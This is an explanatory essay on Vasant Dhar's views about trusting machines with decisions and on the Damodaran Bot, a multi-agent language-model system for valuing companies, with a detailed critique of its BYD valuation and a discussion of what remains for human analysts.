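# Vasant Dhar on AI, expertise and the future of professional work

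## Which decisions Dhar would hand to a machine

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, studies when people should let machines decide for them. He has worked in artificial intelligence since 1979. He joined the school in 1983, according to NYU Stern's faculty profile, *Vasant Dhar*. In 1994 he brought machine learning to the bank Morgan Stanley, and in 1998 he founded SCT Capital, a fund whose algorithms still trade every day, he told Sincere in *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*. In his book *Thinking With Machines*, which Business Wire's *AI Pioneer Vasant Dhar Releases Groundbreaking New Book* announced in November 2025, he expects AI to strengthen some people and weaken others.

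### How expertise got into machines

The decisions a machine can make depend on the knowledge it has. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) divides the history of AI into four ways of getting knowledge into machines, each of which overcame an obstacle that had stalled the one before.

From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, programmers questioned experts and wrote down the answers as rules. INTERNIST, a system for diagnosis in internal medicine, stored its knowledge as a web of links between diseases and symptoms. Dhar saw it in Pittsburgh, where he earned his doctorate. He told The Motley Fool (2026) that it drew information out of an expert and reached the correct diagnosis, and that he decided then what to do with his life.

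Expert systems of this kind had one part that stored rules and another that kept track of the current patient. In Dhar's example, one rule says that excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, leads to high pallor, though a doctor would more likely expect yellow skin. If the patient looked unusually pale, the program looked for a rule that ended in pallor and suggested excess bilirubin as a possible cause.

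Experts have tacit knowledge, which they gain from experience but cannot fully state. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a patient is in danger before being able to point to a sign. A program made of written rules contained only what people had managed to write down, so it lacked tacit knowledge. Experts and programmers could work together for years, even decades, and still produce a system that broke down as it grew and made mistakes of common sense. The CYC project tried to write common sense into a machine, but it did not work as its designers had hoped.

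In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers stopped asking experts for rules and let programs find them in data. To predict pneumonia, they collected the records of patients with and without it, and an algorithm searched for the relationships that minimized its prediction errors. People still had to prepare the data for the algorithm, for example by turning a scan into a list of terms such as "inflammation". Deep learning, the third stage, removed much of that labour. Its networks take in raw images, sound or text and build their own features in layers. A vision system, for example, detects lines and curves first, then windows, doors and street signs.

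The fourth stage combines expertise with common sense in one general model. A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and write. Predicting words well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world. Dhar gives the example of two sentences in which a chicken didn't cross the road, first "because it was wet" and then "because it was tired". The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know about roads and chickens to tell that "it" means the road in the first sentence and the chicken in the second.

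According to Dhar, this got around the old obstacle because expertise, common sense and tacit knowledge are all embedded in language, and people had put an enormous amount of language on the internet. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect a model to pick up what experts never put into words. We have to find out by trying how much of an expert's skill falls into that category.

Language models are also harder to inspect than expert systems. A programmer could open an expert system and read the rule behind a diagnosis, but a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. Dhar wrote in 2023 that such models fill gaps in their knowledge with credible but wrong answers, and that they can answer the same question differently at different times. People expect this inconsistency from each other but are not used to it from machines.

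Language models can also work together as agents. An agent here is a language model that has one job, such as reading the news or changing a spreadsheet, and can pass its results to other agents. In *DBOT*, Dhar and Sedoc (2025) trace the idea to the computer scientist Alan Kay, who in the 1970s modelled intelligence as objects sending each other messages. Kay's messages were exact commands, such as a command to turn an object by 180 degrees. Today's agents can take a plain-English instruction to summarise news about a company whenever it appears, and work out how to do so.

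### The trust rule

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, published in the Harvard Business Review, Dhar (2016) proposed that trust in a machine's decisions should depend on how often it is wrong and how serious the consequences of an error are. He based this on some 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports.

Dhar's article maps problems on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than random the best current systems perform. A coin toss sits at the far left, followed by long-term investing and then short-term and high-frequency trading, which are only slightly more predictable. Credit card fraud and spam are further right, and driverless cars are further still because the physics of driving is well understood. The vertical axis is the cost of each error. Dhar draws an upward-sloping line, the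 "automation frontier", to separate the problems machines can decide, which fall below it, from those people should decide. The line slopes upward because the more an error costs, the more predictable a problem has to be before a machine can decide it.

A trading algorithm that is wrong almost half the time can be a good candidate for automation, because its typical mistake loses a little money on one trade among thousands. A self-driving car may not be, even if it is hardly ever wrong, because a mistake can kill someone.

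Dhar gives no formula for the line, but a simple example shows why it slopes. Suppose you will accept an average loss of $1 per decision from the machine's errors. You could then tolerate errors that cost up to about $2 each if the machine errs 49% of the time, or up to $1 million each if it errs once in a million decisions. An average is probably too lenient a test for the second case, and when Dhar restated the rule a year later, he asked about the consequences "especially in the worst case".

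More data and better algorithms move problems to the right on the map, and tighter regulation moves them up by making errors more expensive. In 2016 Dhar placed diabetes prediction above the line, because a missed case could lead to the loss of a limb and a false alarm to needless drugs or tests, but he thought genomic data might one day move it below. He also noted that averages hide unusual cases. A machine may behave unpredictably in a new situation, and he called this perhaps the biggest challenge to deploying such systems.

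Driverless cars have since tested the rule. Acronym's *When is it safe to trust AI?* reports that Dhar's 2025 book, where the map has become a "trust heatmap", suggests people may look back on 2025 as a turning point for the cars' awareness of their surroundings. The record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, looks good. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* counts two deaths and one serious injury in crashes involving its driverless cars, and the Waymo was not at fault in any of those crashes. According to the same essay, though, public trust has not kept up with the safety data.

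The rule can be read as a description of what people accept or as advice. As a description, it handles the Waymo case easily, because people consider a death caused by a machine a very serious error. As advice, it leaves out how often the human would have been wrong. A car that rarely kills would be a poor replacement for a driver who never does, but an excellent one for the drivers we have. Dhar wrote in 2016 that machines can learn to drive much more safely than people do, on average, but his map has no axis for comparing machine and human error. It also has no axis for the gain from a correct decision, which is the reason to run a trading algorithm that loses 49 times in 100.

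The map also doesn't cover what happens after the machine fails. In *Machines Make Mistakes*, Dhar wrote about accidents with automated planes and cars. Besides the question of trust, he asked how people take back control when things go wrong.

### Why short-term trading went first

Finance illustrates the rule because machines took over some of its decisions early and hardly touched others. Dhar and his NYU colleague João Sedoc sort these decisions by how long the investor holds an investment. Their table describes the situation before DBOT, the bot they built to bring AI into long-term investing.

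| Type of investing | Holding period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency | Less than a day | Algorithms |
| Short-term | Days to weeks | Algorithms and people |
| Long-term | Months to years | People |

Short-term trading relies mainly on prices, which give an algorithm a constant supply of examples to learn from. The state of a company's business changes slowly, so it matters little over a few days but a great deal over several years. Neither of the older ways of teaching a machine worked for long-term investing. Nobody could write down the rules, even though Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had set out in 1934 how to value a company from its finances. As Dhar and Sedoc put it, no Graham and Dodd algorithm exists. There were also too few examples for a machine to learn the rules by itself.

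The bottom row of the table slightly oversimplifies. Fund managers have used factor models for decades. These models explain a share's return by traits such as the company's size or its price relative to its book value, and anyone can test them on past data. Dhar and Sedoc acknowledge that such models have been the main tool of quantitative investing, but they object that the models use only surface characteristics and miss context, such as a shift in competition that is just showing up in the news.

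In the 2016 article, Dhar wrote that people do poorly at long-term investing, typically no better than random. This is in tension with his undated comment to the magazine OZY, reproduced in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses the future of work in investment management*. There he argued that machines might take all the remaining jobs in short- and medium-term money management, while long-term judgments of a company's quality stayed distinctly human. Both can be true, but then those judgments would stay human only because nobody had found a way to train a machine to make them, not because people make them well.

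The number of decisions also matters because a tiny advantage shows only over many repetitions. Dhar likes a statistic from the tennis player Roger Federer, who won 54% of his points and 80% of his 1,526 matches. Dhar told The Motley Fool that 54% would be superb in markets, provided that wins and losses are the same size.

A 51% success rate can be enough if a program makes many independent bets. Suppose it makes 10,000 bets of $1, each with a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1. Ignoring trading costs, the expected gain is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 dollars per bet, or $200 in total. The standard deviation of the total is about √10,000 = 100 dollars, so the expected gain is two standard deviations above zero and the chance of ending ahead is about 98%.

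With only 100 bets, the expected gain falls to $2 but the standard deviation falls only to $10. The chance of ending ahead drops to about 54%, with another 8% or so for breaking even. This is because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. An investor with the same edge who picks 20 companies a year would need 500 years to make 10,000 bets.

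In real trading, a cost of two cents on each $1 bet would wipe out the whole advantage. The advantage also tends to shrink as traders bet more money on it. In *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market*, Dhar (2020) calls it a sobering law that a program's performance falls as its capacity grows.

This result, though, depends mostly on the assumption that the bets are independent. If the correlation between any two of the 10,000 bets were just 0.01, the expected gain would still be $200, but the standard deviation would rise from about $100 to about $1,000. The chance of ending ahead would fall to roughly 58% (treating the total as bell-shaped), and almost all the protection from making many bets would be lost.

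The most serious gap in the trust rule is that it considers the cost of each error separately. Davies (2026), in *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job*, explains what traders call crowding. Funds run similar mathematics on the same data and end up holding the same portfolio. When something goes wrong, they all try to sell at once, find too few buyers, and lose far more than they expected. Each fund could have placed its own algorithm correctly on Dhar's map, but the cost of an error depended on how many others were making it, which no single user could tell. Dhar now accepts the danger. He told Sincere that the shocks could be bigger if everyone trusts the same AI and acts on the same signal, though he thinks markets are not close to that point yet.

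### What was left for people

Even where the machine had the data, it left some of the work to people. In Dhar's example from Wall Street, an algorithm found that trades were three times as profitable when volatility, the size of price swings, was low, but people had to work out why. The MOST Important Thing's *THE AI RECKONING*, a podcast episode with Dhar, dates his experiment with Wall Street traders to 1994.

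The reason matters because a program that tries enough patterns will always find some that fit by luck. If it tests 1,000 worthless patterns against a standard that chance meets 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. Smith, in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, considers trading algorithms dangerous because they are superb at discovering patterns but useless at judging whether the patterns mean anything. Dhar was more hopeful about much the same division of labour. He told Bloomberg, in a comment quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses how AI is impacting investing*, that machines would do the grunt work of generating and testing hypotheses and then show people where to dig deeper.

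Before language models spread, he was cautious about applying that to jobs in general. Economists had split work into routine tasks, which automation replaced, and nonroutine tasks, which it made more valuable. In *We're asking all the wrong questions about the future of jobs*, Dhar (2017) thought this split was breaking down, because a machine that learns can turn one kind of task into the other. Driving had counted as nonroutine only ten years earlier. A lawyer's memory for precedents loses value once a machine finds them faster, but he thought at the time that preparing the argument was still a human task.

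Job titles hide all of this, so Dhar asked for research at the level of tasks, such as how much of their time lawyers spend researching, writing and talking, and what the market pays for each. He called such a record the "digital fingerprint" of work. He offered no forecast of his own, and held that without this record nobody had a basis for predicting the future of jobs.

In April 2019 Dhar said that plenty of work would remain, but he questioned whether it would be meaningful, offer room to grow, or be where the value lay. NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar shares his views on the future of work* (2019) quotes him at a CNBC conference: "after the machine does its stuff, how much value will humans add?"

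## How the Damodaran Bot values a company

Long-term investing is short of rules and examples, so Dhar and Sedoc set out to copy one person, Aswath Damodaran. He teaches finance at NYU Stern, and people in the industry call him the "dean of valuation". He has published thousands of company valuations along with the method behind them, and Dhar and Sedoc know of no other finance expert who has done the same. In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran counts 720 of his blog posts, totalling more than 3,000 pages. He also gives away his recorded classes and spreadsheets.

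### Three simpler attempts

Before building the Damodaran Bot (DBOT), Dhar and Sedoc tried ChatGPT. In early November 2024 they asked it for a yes or no on whether to buy the S&P 500 index, Microsoft, Google, the chip designer Nvidia and the Chinese electric carmaker BYD, each with a one-year horizon. ChatGPT answered yes to everything except Nvidia. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and it listed pros and cons but reached no decision. When they pressed for one, it reversed its advice on both Nvidia and BYD. Telling it to work through the pros and cons first changed the result again.

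Backtesting is also difficult because the answers depend on how a question is worded. A backtest runs an investment method on past data to see how it would have performed, but a question can be worded in endless ways, so there is no single method to test.

Next they tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog, *Musings on Markets*. The resulting model imitated Damodaran's writing style but not his analysis. It based its valuations on what it had learned in training, without any outside calculation, so apart from the style, its reports could have come from any analyst.

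In their last attempt, Dhar and Sedoc asked the "deep research" modes of Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini for an analysis in Damodaran's style. These modes plan a series of steps, search the web, reason about what they find and write a report. The reports were better than the fine-tuned model's, but they mostly combined news stories with other people's valuations and treated the company's cash flows superficially.

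These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models would do. Dhar and Sedoc had noticed better reasoning in GPT-4.5, Gemini 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the time they finished the paper, and they designed the bot so they could swap in newer models.

### The calculation

DBOT uses Damodaran's "Ginzu" spreadsheet to calculate a free cash flow valuation, which estimates what a company is worth by adding up its expected future cash, discounted to today. Future cash is discounted because money received today can be invested, which makes it worth more than the same amount received in ten years.

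Damodaran's phrase for the method is "stories to numbers". A story about a carmaker that wins customers by cutting prices, for example, becomes fast sales growth with a thin margin. The numbers go into four value drivers:

- sales growth
- operating margin, the share of sales left as profit before interest and tax
- cost of capital, the yearly return that the company's investors require
- sales per unit of capital, which measures how much in sales the company gets from each dollar it invests

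The free cash flow (FCF) in any year is then

FCF = sales × margin × (1 − tax rate) − increase in sales ÷ sales per unit of capital

The last term is the new capital that the company needs in order to grow. The spreadsheet forecasts ten years one by one and covers all the later years with a single terminal value (TV):

Value of operations = FCF₁/(1 + r) + FCF₂/(1 + r)² + … + FCF₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + TV/(1 + r)¹⁰

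TV = FCF₁₁/(r − g)

Here r is the cost of capital and g is the growth rate after year ten, assumed to last forever. To get the value of a share, you subtract the company's debt, add its cash and other investments, and divide by the number of shares.

### How the agents work together

The language models choose the inputs. Dhar and Sedoc used OpenAI's GPT-4o series and split the work among agents, because narrow tasks are easier to design and test. Every agent except the one that reads the news receives Damodaran's explanation of the spreadsheet.

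The valuation agent fills in the spreadsheet from financial databases. The consensus agent looks up what other analysts expect, and the comparables agent looks up similar companies, usually in the same industry. The sensitivity agent varies the value drivers and records how the valuation changes. The news agent reads articles from outlets such as the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times in three passes, first only the headline, then the first paragraph as well, and finally the whole article. At each pass it assesses whether the news matters for the valuation.

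A supervisor agent runs the others. It first calls each agent in a fixed order, and the spreadsheet recalculates the value after every step. Then, in a loop, the language model receives the current inputs and valuation and picks the agent to call next, looking for whatever might best explain the gap between the estimate and the market price. The loop ends when the estimate settles (Dhar and Sedoc do not define how little it has to move) or when the model chooses to stop. They write that they "abdicate control" of this choice to the model, and call that both a gift and a risk.

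A plotting agent then draws the charts, a writer drafts the report, and a critic checks it for unresolved points, unverified data, missing sources and length. The writer has read-only access to the spreadsheet. The process takes a few minutes per company, so the bot could value the S&P 500 in a day. Dhar told Sincere that Damodaran might publish one or two valuations a month.

The loop can make mispriced shares harder to find, because the sensitivity agent can adjust the value drivers to bring the estimate closer to the market price. An estimate that has moved towards the price is weaker evidence that the price is wrong. Taken literally, the published algorithm would also discard every adjustment the agents had made, because after the loop it rebuilds the spreadsheet's inputs from the company's raw data. The running program presumably does something else.

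### The BYD valuation

Dhar and Sedoc print one full report, which the bot wrote about BYD on 4 November 2024. The bot valued the company at 420.60 a share against a market price of 253.60, which made the shares a clear buy.

The bot assumed that sales would grow by 10% in the next year and 7% a year for the following four years, with growth then slowing to 4.37% by year ten. The operating margin would rise from 5% to 7%, and the cost of capital would fall from 8.89% to 8.70%. Each unit of capital would support 1.20 in sales at first and 1.60 later. These inputs led to the following sum.

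| Item | Millions (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Ten years of cash flows, discounted | 41,092 |
| Terminal value, discounted | 346,028 |
| **Value of operations** | **387,120** |
| Debt | −46,886 |
| Cash | +91,735 |
| Other investments | +29,849 |
| **Value of equity** | **461,817** |
| Shares | 1,098 |
| **Value per share** | **420.60** |

The spreadsheet's arithmetic is correct. Recalculating from the same inputs gives both discounted figures if the margin reaches 7% in year six and BYD invests a year ahead of expected sales. Under those assumptions, BYD's free cash flow is negative for the first four years. The terminal value makes up 89% of the value of operations, so nearly all of that value depends on what happens after year ten.

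Growth adds value only when new capital earns more than it costs. In BYD's terminal value both rates are 8.70%, so the long-run growth rate makes no difference. BYD earns 70,184 million after tax in year eleven. To grow by 4.37% a year, it has to reinvest 4.37/8.70 of that profit, or about half, which leaves 34,930 million. Dividing that by the difference between 8.70% and 4.37% gives a terminal value of about 807 billion before discounting. If BYD did not grow at all, it could pay out the full 70,184 million, and dividing that by 8.70% also gives about 807 billion.

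In the first five years, new capital earns less than it costs. Each unit of new capital supports 1.20 in sales, so even at the full 7% margin and a 17.07% tax rate, it earns about 7% a year after tax, against a cost of 8.89%. Raising growth in years two to five from 7% to 8% would therefore lower the bot's valuation by about 8 a share. With these inputs, Damodaran's doubt about how fast electric cars will spread would hardly change the valuation, but a doubt about BYD's margin would change it a lot.

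The bot's sensitivity table does not show this. Its values range only from 417.54 to 468.50 a share, for sales growth of 5% to 12% and margins of 6% to 8%, and the report cites this narrow range as a sign of "strong resilience". But the figures match the formula only if growth and margin change in the next year alone and the later targets stay the same, so the bot tested just one of the unlimited number of years in the valuation. Lowering the long-run margin from 7% to 6% would cut the valuation to about 343 a share, far below anything in the table.

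### Checking the report against BYD's accounts

Dhar and Sedoc wrote that they "found no errors" in the BYD report. It has several, and one of them reverses the recommendation.

The report puts dollar signs on amounts that are in yuan. It gives BYD's latest yearly revenue as $682,292 million. BYD's *Annual Report 2024* gives 2023 revenue as 602,315 million yuan. Adding revenue for the first nine months of 2024 and subtracting revenue for the same months of 2023, both from BYD's *2024 Third Quarterly Report* (2024), gives 602,315 + 502,251 − 422,275 = 682,291 million yuan. The bot's cash figure also matches the accounts in yuan. The dollar signs make BYD look about seven times its real size, since Yicai Global's *BYD's Revenue Exceeds Tesla's in Third Quarter for First Time* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2024 at $70.5 billion. Elsewhere the report gives 2023 revenue as 662.6 billion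 yuan, which is 10% too high. Neither error affects the valuation, because the spreadsheet used yuan throughout and did not use the wrong 2023 figure.

The bot overstated BYD's value per share because it divided the equity of the whole company by only the H shares, which trade in Hong Kong. In a November 2024 filing, BYD (2024) listed 1,098 million H shares and 1,811 million A shares, which trade in mainland China, for a total of 2,909 million. Dividing by all the shares gives about 159 yuan each, well below the price of 253.60, so on the bot's own assumptions BYD was a sell. That holds even if the price was in Hong Kong dollars, since 159 yuan was worth only about 174 of them. The bot also failed to deduct the 13,340 million yuan that belonged to outside shareholders in BYD's subsidiaries. Deducting it would lower the value by another 4 or 5 yuan a share.

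The error would be easy to miss and easy to make, for example by looking up only the Hong Kong listing. Damodaran doesn't mention it either in the comments on the report that Dhar and Sedoc quote. BYD's shares had risen considerably by the time they wrote the paper, so a recommendation based on a wrong share count would have made money, but one good outcome is very weak evidence that a valuation was right.

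### The bot and Damodaran on SpaceX

Dhar gave Sincere a more recent example, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Damodaran had valued it at around $1.2 trillion, while the bot's figure was roughly $600 billion. Dhar attributed the difference to SpaceX's AI business, xAI, which needs enormous spending and may not pay off. He thought the bot questioned some of the assumptions, while Damodaran accepted the company's numbers more readily.

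That explanation doesn't fit Damodaran's own account very well. He arrived at $1.2 trillion before SpaceX published its prospectus, using scraps of information, including leaked figures. In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, Damodaran (2026) then went through the prospectus and wrote that its estimate of a $28 trillion market "borders on fantasy". SpaceX put the AI part of that market at $26 trillion, and he put it at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. He doubled his revenue target for the AI business to $160 billion but cut its long-run margin from 45% to 25%. After these and other changes, his estimate of the value of the business rose only slightly, to $1.22 trillion. Adding cash from the offering brought his estimate for the equity to about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 a share.

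Some of the gap may have come from the user's investment thesis. Dhar told Sincere that the bot values a company based on a thesis the user supplies, but he didn't say which one it was given for SpaceX.

The bot's valuation was off from Damodaran's by half, but both implied that the offering price was too high. The share price has not yet shown which valuation was closer. Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026) put the company at about $2.64 trillion on 16 June, days after trading began. A month later the shares fell below the offering price of $135 for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026).

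SpaceX's Class A shares traded at $127.44 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). That was 6% below the offering price, but well above Damodaran's $100 and far above the bot's figure, which comes to about $46 a share in proportion to the offering. Five months is a short test of a method meant to work over years.

### What Dhar and Sedoc have not tested

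Dhar and Sedoc regard stability as the bot's great advantage over ChatGPT. They wrote that its valuations of BYD were "remarkably stable" over a month in the autumn of 2024, even though its report titles ranged from "The Rise of the Dragon" to "Racing Forward or Running on Empty?". They did not list the valuations or give any measure of how much they varied. Valuations that repeated the same mistake would also look stable. For example, if every run used only the H shares, every valuation was too high by a factor of 2.6.

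They also stress that investors can backtest the bot, but the paper contains no backtest, and they do not appear to have published one since. Backtesting the bot would be harder than backtesting a trading rule because GPT-4o's training data runs into 2023. If you asked it to value Nvidia as of 2019, that data would already include what happened to the company afterwards. A fair test would have to start where the training data ends, which leaves little time to judge investments that last years. Valuing 500 companies at once would partly make up for the short period, but only if the bot's errors were independent from one company to the next.

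Testing how well the bot imitates Damodaran would be much easier. He keeps publishing valuations, so Dhar and Sedoc could run the bot on the same companies just before he publishes and compare the numbers. Their paper does not make this comparison even for BYD, since it gives no valuation of the company by Damodaran.

Dhar and Sedoc say most people cannot tell the bot's report from a professional's, but they describe no blind test. Passing one would prove little about the valuation anyway, because when they pushed the bot to write both a bullish and a bearish report on BYD, it made a convincing case for each from the same numbers.

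Damodaran says that Dhar called him in the eleventh week of the spring 2024 semester, told him about the bot, and proposed comparing its valuations with those of the best students in Damodaran's class. Neither seems to have published a result of the comparison.

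## What remains for analysts when the machine does the analysis

When Dhar and Sedoc showed Damodaran the BYD report, he called it "for the most part, well done". He thought much of it would have fitted into half the pages, and he has found that AI tends to overdo write-ups because it has so many earlier ones to draw on. Dhar and Sedoc can fix the length by changing the critic agent's instructions. They pressed him for what was missing from the substance, and he gave them three questions:

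- Will the move to electric cars be as smooth as people predict?
- Where is the Chinese government in the BYD story?
- Will the market split into cheap and upscale cars, with BYD dominating the cheap end and Tesla the upscale one?

Dhar and Sedoc call these framing questions. An analyst asks them before the analysis, and they decide what the analysis is about.

### From a question to a value driver

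The question about a split market leads to the operating margin. If BYD can sell only cheap cars, competition on price will squeeze its profit on each one. The bot assumed that BYD's margin would rise from 5% to 7%. If it stays at 5% instead, the same formula gives about 265 a share rather than 420.60. That is close to the market price of 253.60, so the apparent bargain almost disappears. (With all of BYD's shares counted, the value falls from about 159 yuan to about 100.)

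Selling more cheap cars would not make up for the thin margin. Even at a 7% margin, new capital earned less than it cost in the early years of the bot's forecast. At a 5% margin, it would earn only about 5% a year, so faster growth would lower the value of the shares further.

Damodaran's other two questions are harder to turn into numbers. He expects electric cars to spread more slowly than forecast and hybrids to make a comeback, which Dhar and Sedoc take to mean slower sales growth. But BYD also sells plug-in hybrids, so a comeback would not necessarily hurt it. The other question is about Beijing. An earlier report by the bot mentioned the government, but not how or why it would help or hinder BYD abroad. Someone has to decide that before it is clear which value driver to change, and in which direction.

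Damodaran's valuation of Nvidia in June 2023 also began with a framing question. He asked whether AI was an incremental or a disruptive technology, because disruptive technologies tend to create bigger markets with less certain margins. He had thought it incremental until ChatGPT appeared. Looking at personal computers, the internet, smartphones and social media, he found that these disruptions had been good for the stock market on average but had produced few big winners and many losers. Nvidia's size and position made it a likely winner with a low risk of failure, which supported a lower cost of capital. Even so, Dhar and Sedoc cite Nvidia as a prime example of a share that Damodaran sold too early.

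### Why the questions are hard to automate

Dhar and Sedoc borrow the term "ill-structured problems" from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon described these in 1973 as problems with no clear definition until someone asks the right question or makes an assumption that narrows them down. Valuing BYD is such a problem. The spreadsheet has a cell for the margin, but nothing in it suggests that the margin depends on whether the car market splits. The bot's search also starts from the gap between its estimate and the market price, which may not lead it to that question if other investors have overlooked it too.

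They also draw on the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters and called them superforecasters. Superforecasters tend to start with an outside view, asking what someone who knew nothing about the subject would ask. To estimate the chance of a recession next year, most people go straight to the latest employment figures. A superforecaster first asks how often recessions have happened in the past hundred years. If the answer were 15 years in 100, the superforecaster would start at this "base rate" of 15% and then adjust it up or down based on current news.

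Damodaran's Nvidia questions fit this description well, but his BYD questions less so. Dhar and Sedoc treat the question about Beijing as one about a base rate, and say the government is almost always involved in large Chinese companies. That is a reason to look into the government's role, but it doesn't distinguish BYD from any other large Chinese company. The question about a split market doesn't ask for a base rate. This matters for automation because anyone can write the instruction "look up the base rate first" for a model, but it is much less clear what instruction would make a model detect that a market may be about to split.

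Most people can't frame questions well either. Damodaran says his students struggle with this because they fail to see the company in its larger setting. Dhar and Sedoc attribute his own skill to tacit knowledge, built up over decades of thinking about valuation and keeping track of his mistakes.

The evidence that the bot can't ask good questions is thin, mainly one expert's comments on one report. A better test would be to have the bot write twenty questions about BYD and ask Damodaran to grade them. That would show whether it can't think of good questions or can't tell which ones matter. Gradient Flow's *Teaching Machines to Value Companies Like a Wall Street Legend* lists better question-asking as part of the long-term plan for the bot.

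### Fewer analysts or more analysis

Dhar and Sedoc expect the industry to need fewer analysts if the bot rivals the average analyst and keeps improving. They think bots like theirs will probably replace junior analysts "(or train them)" and make experienced ones more productive by doing the most laborious work. For the foreseeable future, they expect an expert to supply the questions that frame the analysis. In the longer run, they expect the bot to get better at finding its own questions.

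Their forecast about junior and experienced analysts holds only if the machine's reports are accurate and at least as good as human ones. The BYD report did not meet that standard, and a junior analyst who checked the share count would have changed its "buy" to a "sell". So for now, people still have to check the reports as well as ask the questions, and checking is the sort of task that firms give to juniors.

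Higher productivity doesn't necessarily reduce employment. If each analyst can do twice as much, employment falls only if clients want less than twice as much analysis. In *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, published in May 2026, Dhar argued that the bot's more obvious impact is making new kinds of work possible. An analyst could, for example, examine how various tariff and regulatory regimes would affect technology companies, or run many scenarios for every company in the S&P 500. At Damodaran's pace, one person would need more than 20 years to value all 500 once.

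This is a good argument that there will be more analysis, but it gives less reason to expect more analysts, because Dhar's example needs only one. Five scenarios for each of 500 companies would also produce 2,500 valuations, far more than that analyst could check.

### How Dhar's position moved

In April 2025 Dhar and Sedoc called it an open question how much of Damodaran's tacit knowledge the bot could learn from his writings. By March 2026 Dhar had made up his mind. He wrote in *Are You Obsolete?*, an essay for Psychology Today, that it was "just a matter of time" before AI learned to form the right questions, recognise why a result feels off, and see a dead end even when the theory and the numbers look good.

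Dhar's example is his own latest investment strategy. It took a couple of years to develop, and his client then spent another year "paper trading" it, with pretend money, to get comfortable with it. Dhar now thinks a handful of talented data scientists could do his multi-year work in a few days, as long as they know the right questions to ask and interpret the AI's outputs correctly along the way. He needed decades of experience to learn to do that.

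Nobody seems to have repeated the project to check this estimate. It can hardly include the year of paper trading, because AI can't shorten a trial that the client wants to last a year. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only that AI speeds up the work once someone has asked the questions, not that AI will learn to ask them.

Dhar's prediction relies on the idea that AI can learn vicariously from the experience of many professionals like him. Much of that experience was never written down, but Damodaran suggests another way for AI to learn it when he warns that AI will improve by watching what people do. An analyst who corrects a model all day leaves a record of judgments that nobody would otherwise have written down. That makes Dhar's prediction plausible, but it is hard to test because he gives no date for it. In August 2026 he still attached the old condition, telling Sincere that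 the short answer to whether he is becoming obsolete is yes, but only if whoever or whatever takes over can ask the right questions and interpret the intermediate results.

### Damodaran's reply

In *Beat your Bot*, a talk from August 2024, Damodaran set out how he hoped to stay ahead of the bot. He began by saying that AI is better at mechanical tasks than intuitive ones, and better at following rules than applying principles. Valuations for accounting or legal purposes mostly follow rules, so he expects AI to copy them at no cost. Valuing a business properly takes judgment and should be harder to copy. He added that analysts can make themselves easy to replace if their bias always leads them to the same conclusion, because a machine can predict it.

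His example of an intuitive task was driving among unpredictable human drivers, but driverless taxis have since made that example much less convincing. In the rest of his reply, he lists four habits he thinks will help.

Damodaran wants to stay a generalist. He calls himself a dabbler and cites Tetlock's finding that "foxes", who know a little about many things, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who know a great deal about one. Dhar also relies on Tetlock but gives nearly the opposite advice, since he expects AI to amplify people with deep knowledge of something. Neither argument is entirely convincing. Damodaran contrasts himself with a bot trained to focus on one topic, but the bot's underlying language model was trained on text about almost everything. If generalists have an advantage, it must come from making connections that nobody asked for, because breadth of knowledge no longer sets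 them apart from the machine.

His second habit is to combine stories with numbers. He thinks valuations have got worse as data and models improved, because analysts turned valuation into a mechanical exercise. His story about the sandal maker Birkenstock included its brand, the celebrities who wear its sandals without being paid, and the pair that Margot Robbie wore in the film *Barbie*. The brand helps keep prices, and therefore the margin, high. The film brings a temporary rise in sales and perhaps some lasting customers. An analyst has to decide how much of each effect to include in the forecast.

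The other two habits are practising reasoning and leaving time to daydream. Damodaran has lost his ability to read maps by relying on GPS, and he fears that people will lose their ability to reason if they look up every answer. Reasoning takes longer and sometimes leads to the wrong answer, but it is a skill that needs exercise. He also thinks about finance while he walks his dog, and one walk led to an essay on how catastrophes affect the value of companies. Both habits are ways to keep a person's abilities from declining, but a machine might still have those abilities too.

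In *The AI Disruption*, Damodaran (2026) again recommended all four habits after watching the bot for two years, but he was less confident about storytelling. He wrote that the bot had become much better at it and that he needed to "up my game", a serious concession because he had earlier called storytelling his weak side. He also accepted that the habits may not be enough, and that the bot may soon write his books and teach his classes better than he can. He still recommends them, arguing by analogy with Pascal's wager on the existence of God that people who act as if a bot were learning their job will get better at it, whether or not the bot ever arrives.

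Damodaran and Dhar mostly agree about how the bot will develop, but differ mainly on what a person should do in the meantime.

### What happened to analysts before language models

An earlier wave of automation gives some evidence on what analysts do when machines take over part of their work. In *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, Grennan and Michaely studied analysts at banks and brokers before ChatGPT. They measured a share's exposure to AI by the amount of social media data about it, since investment programs could process this data to predict returns. The average analyst covered 8.5 companies, two of them in the most exposed quarter.

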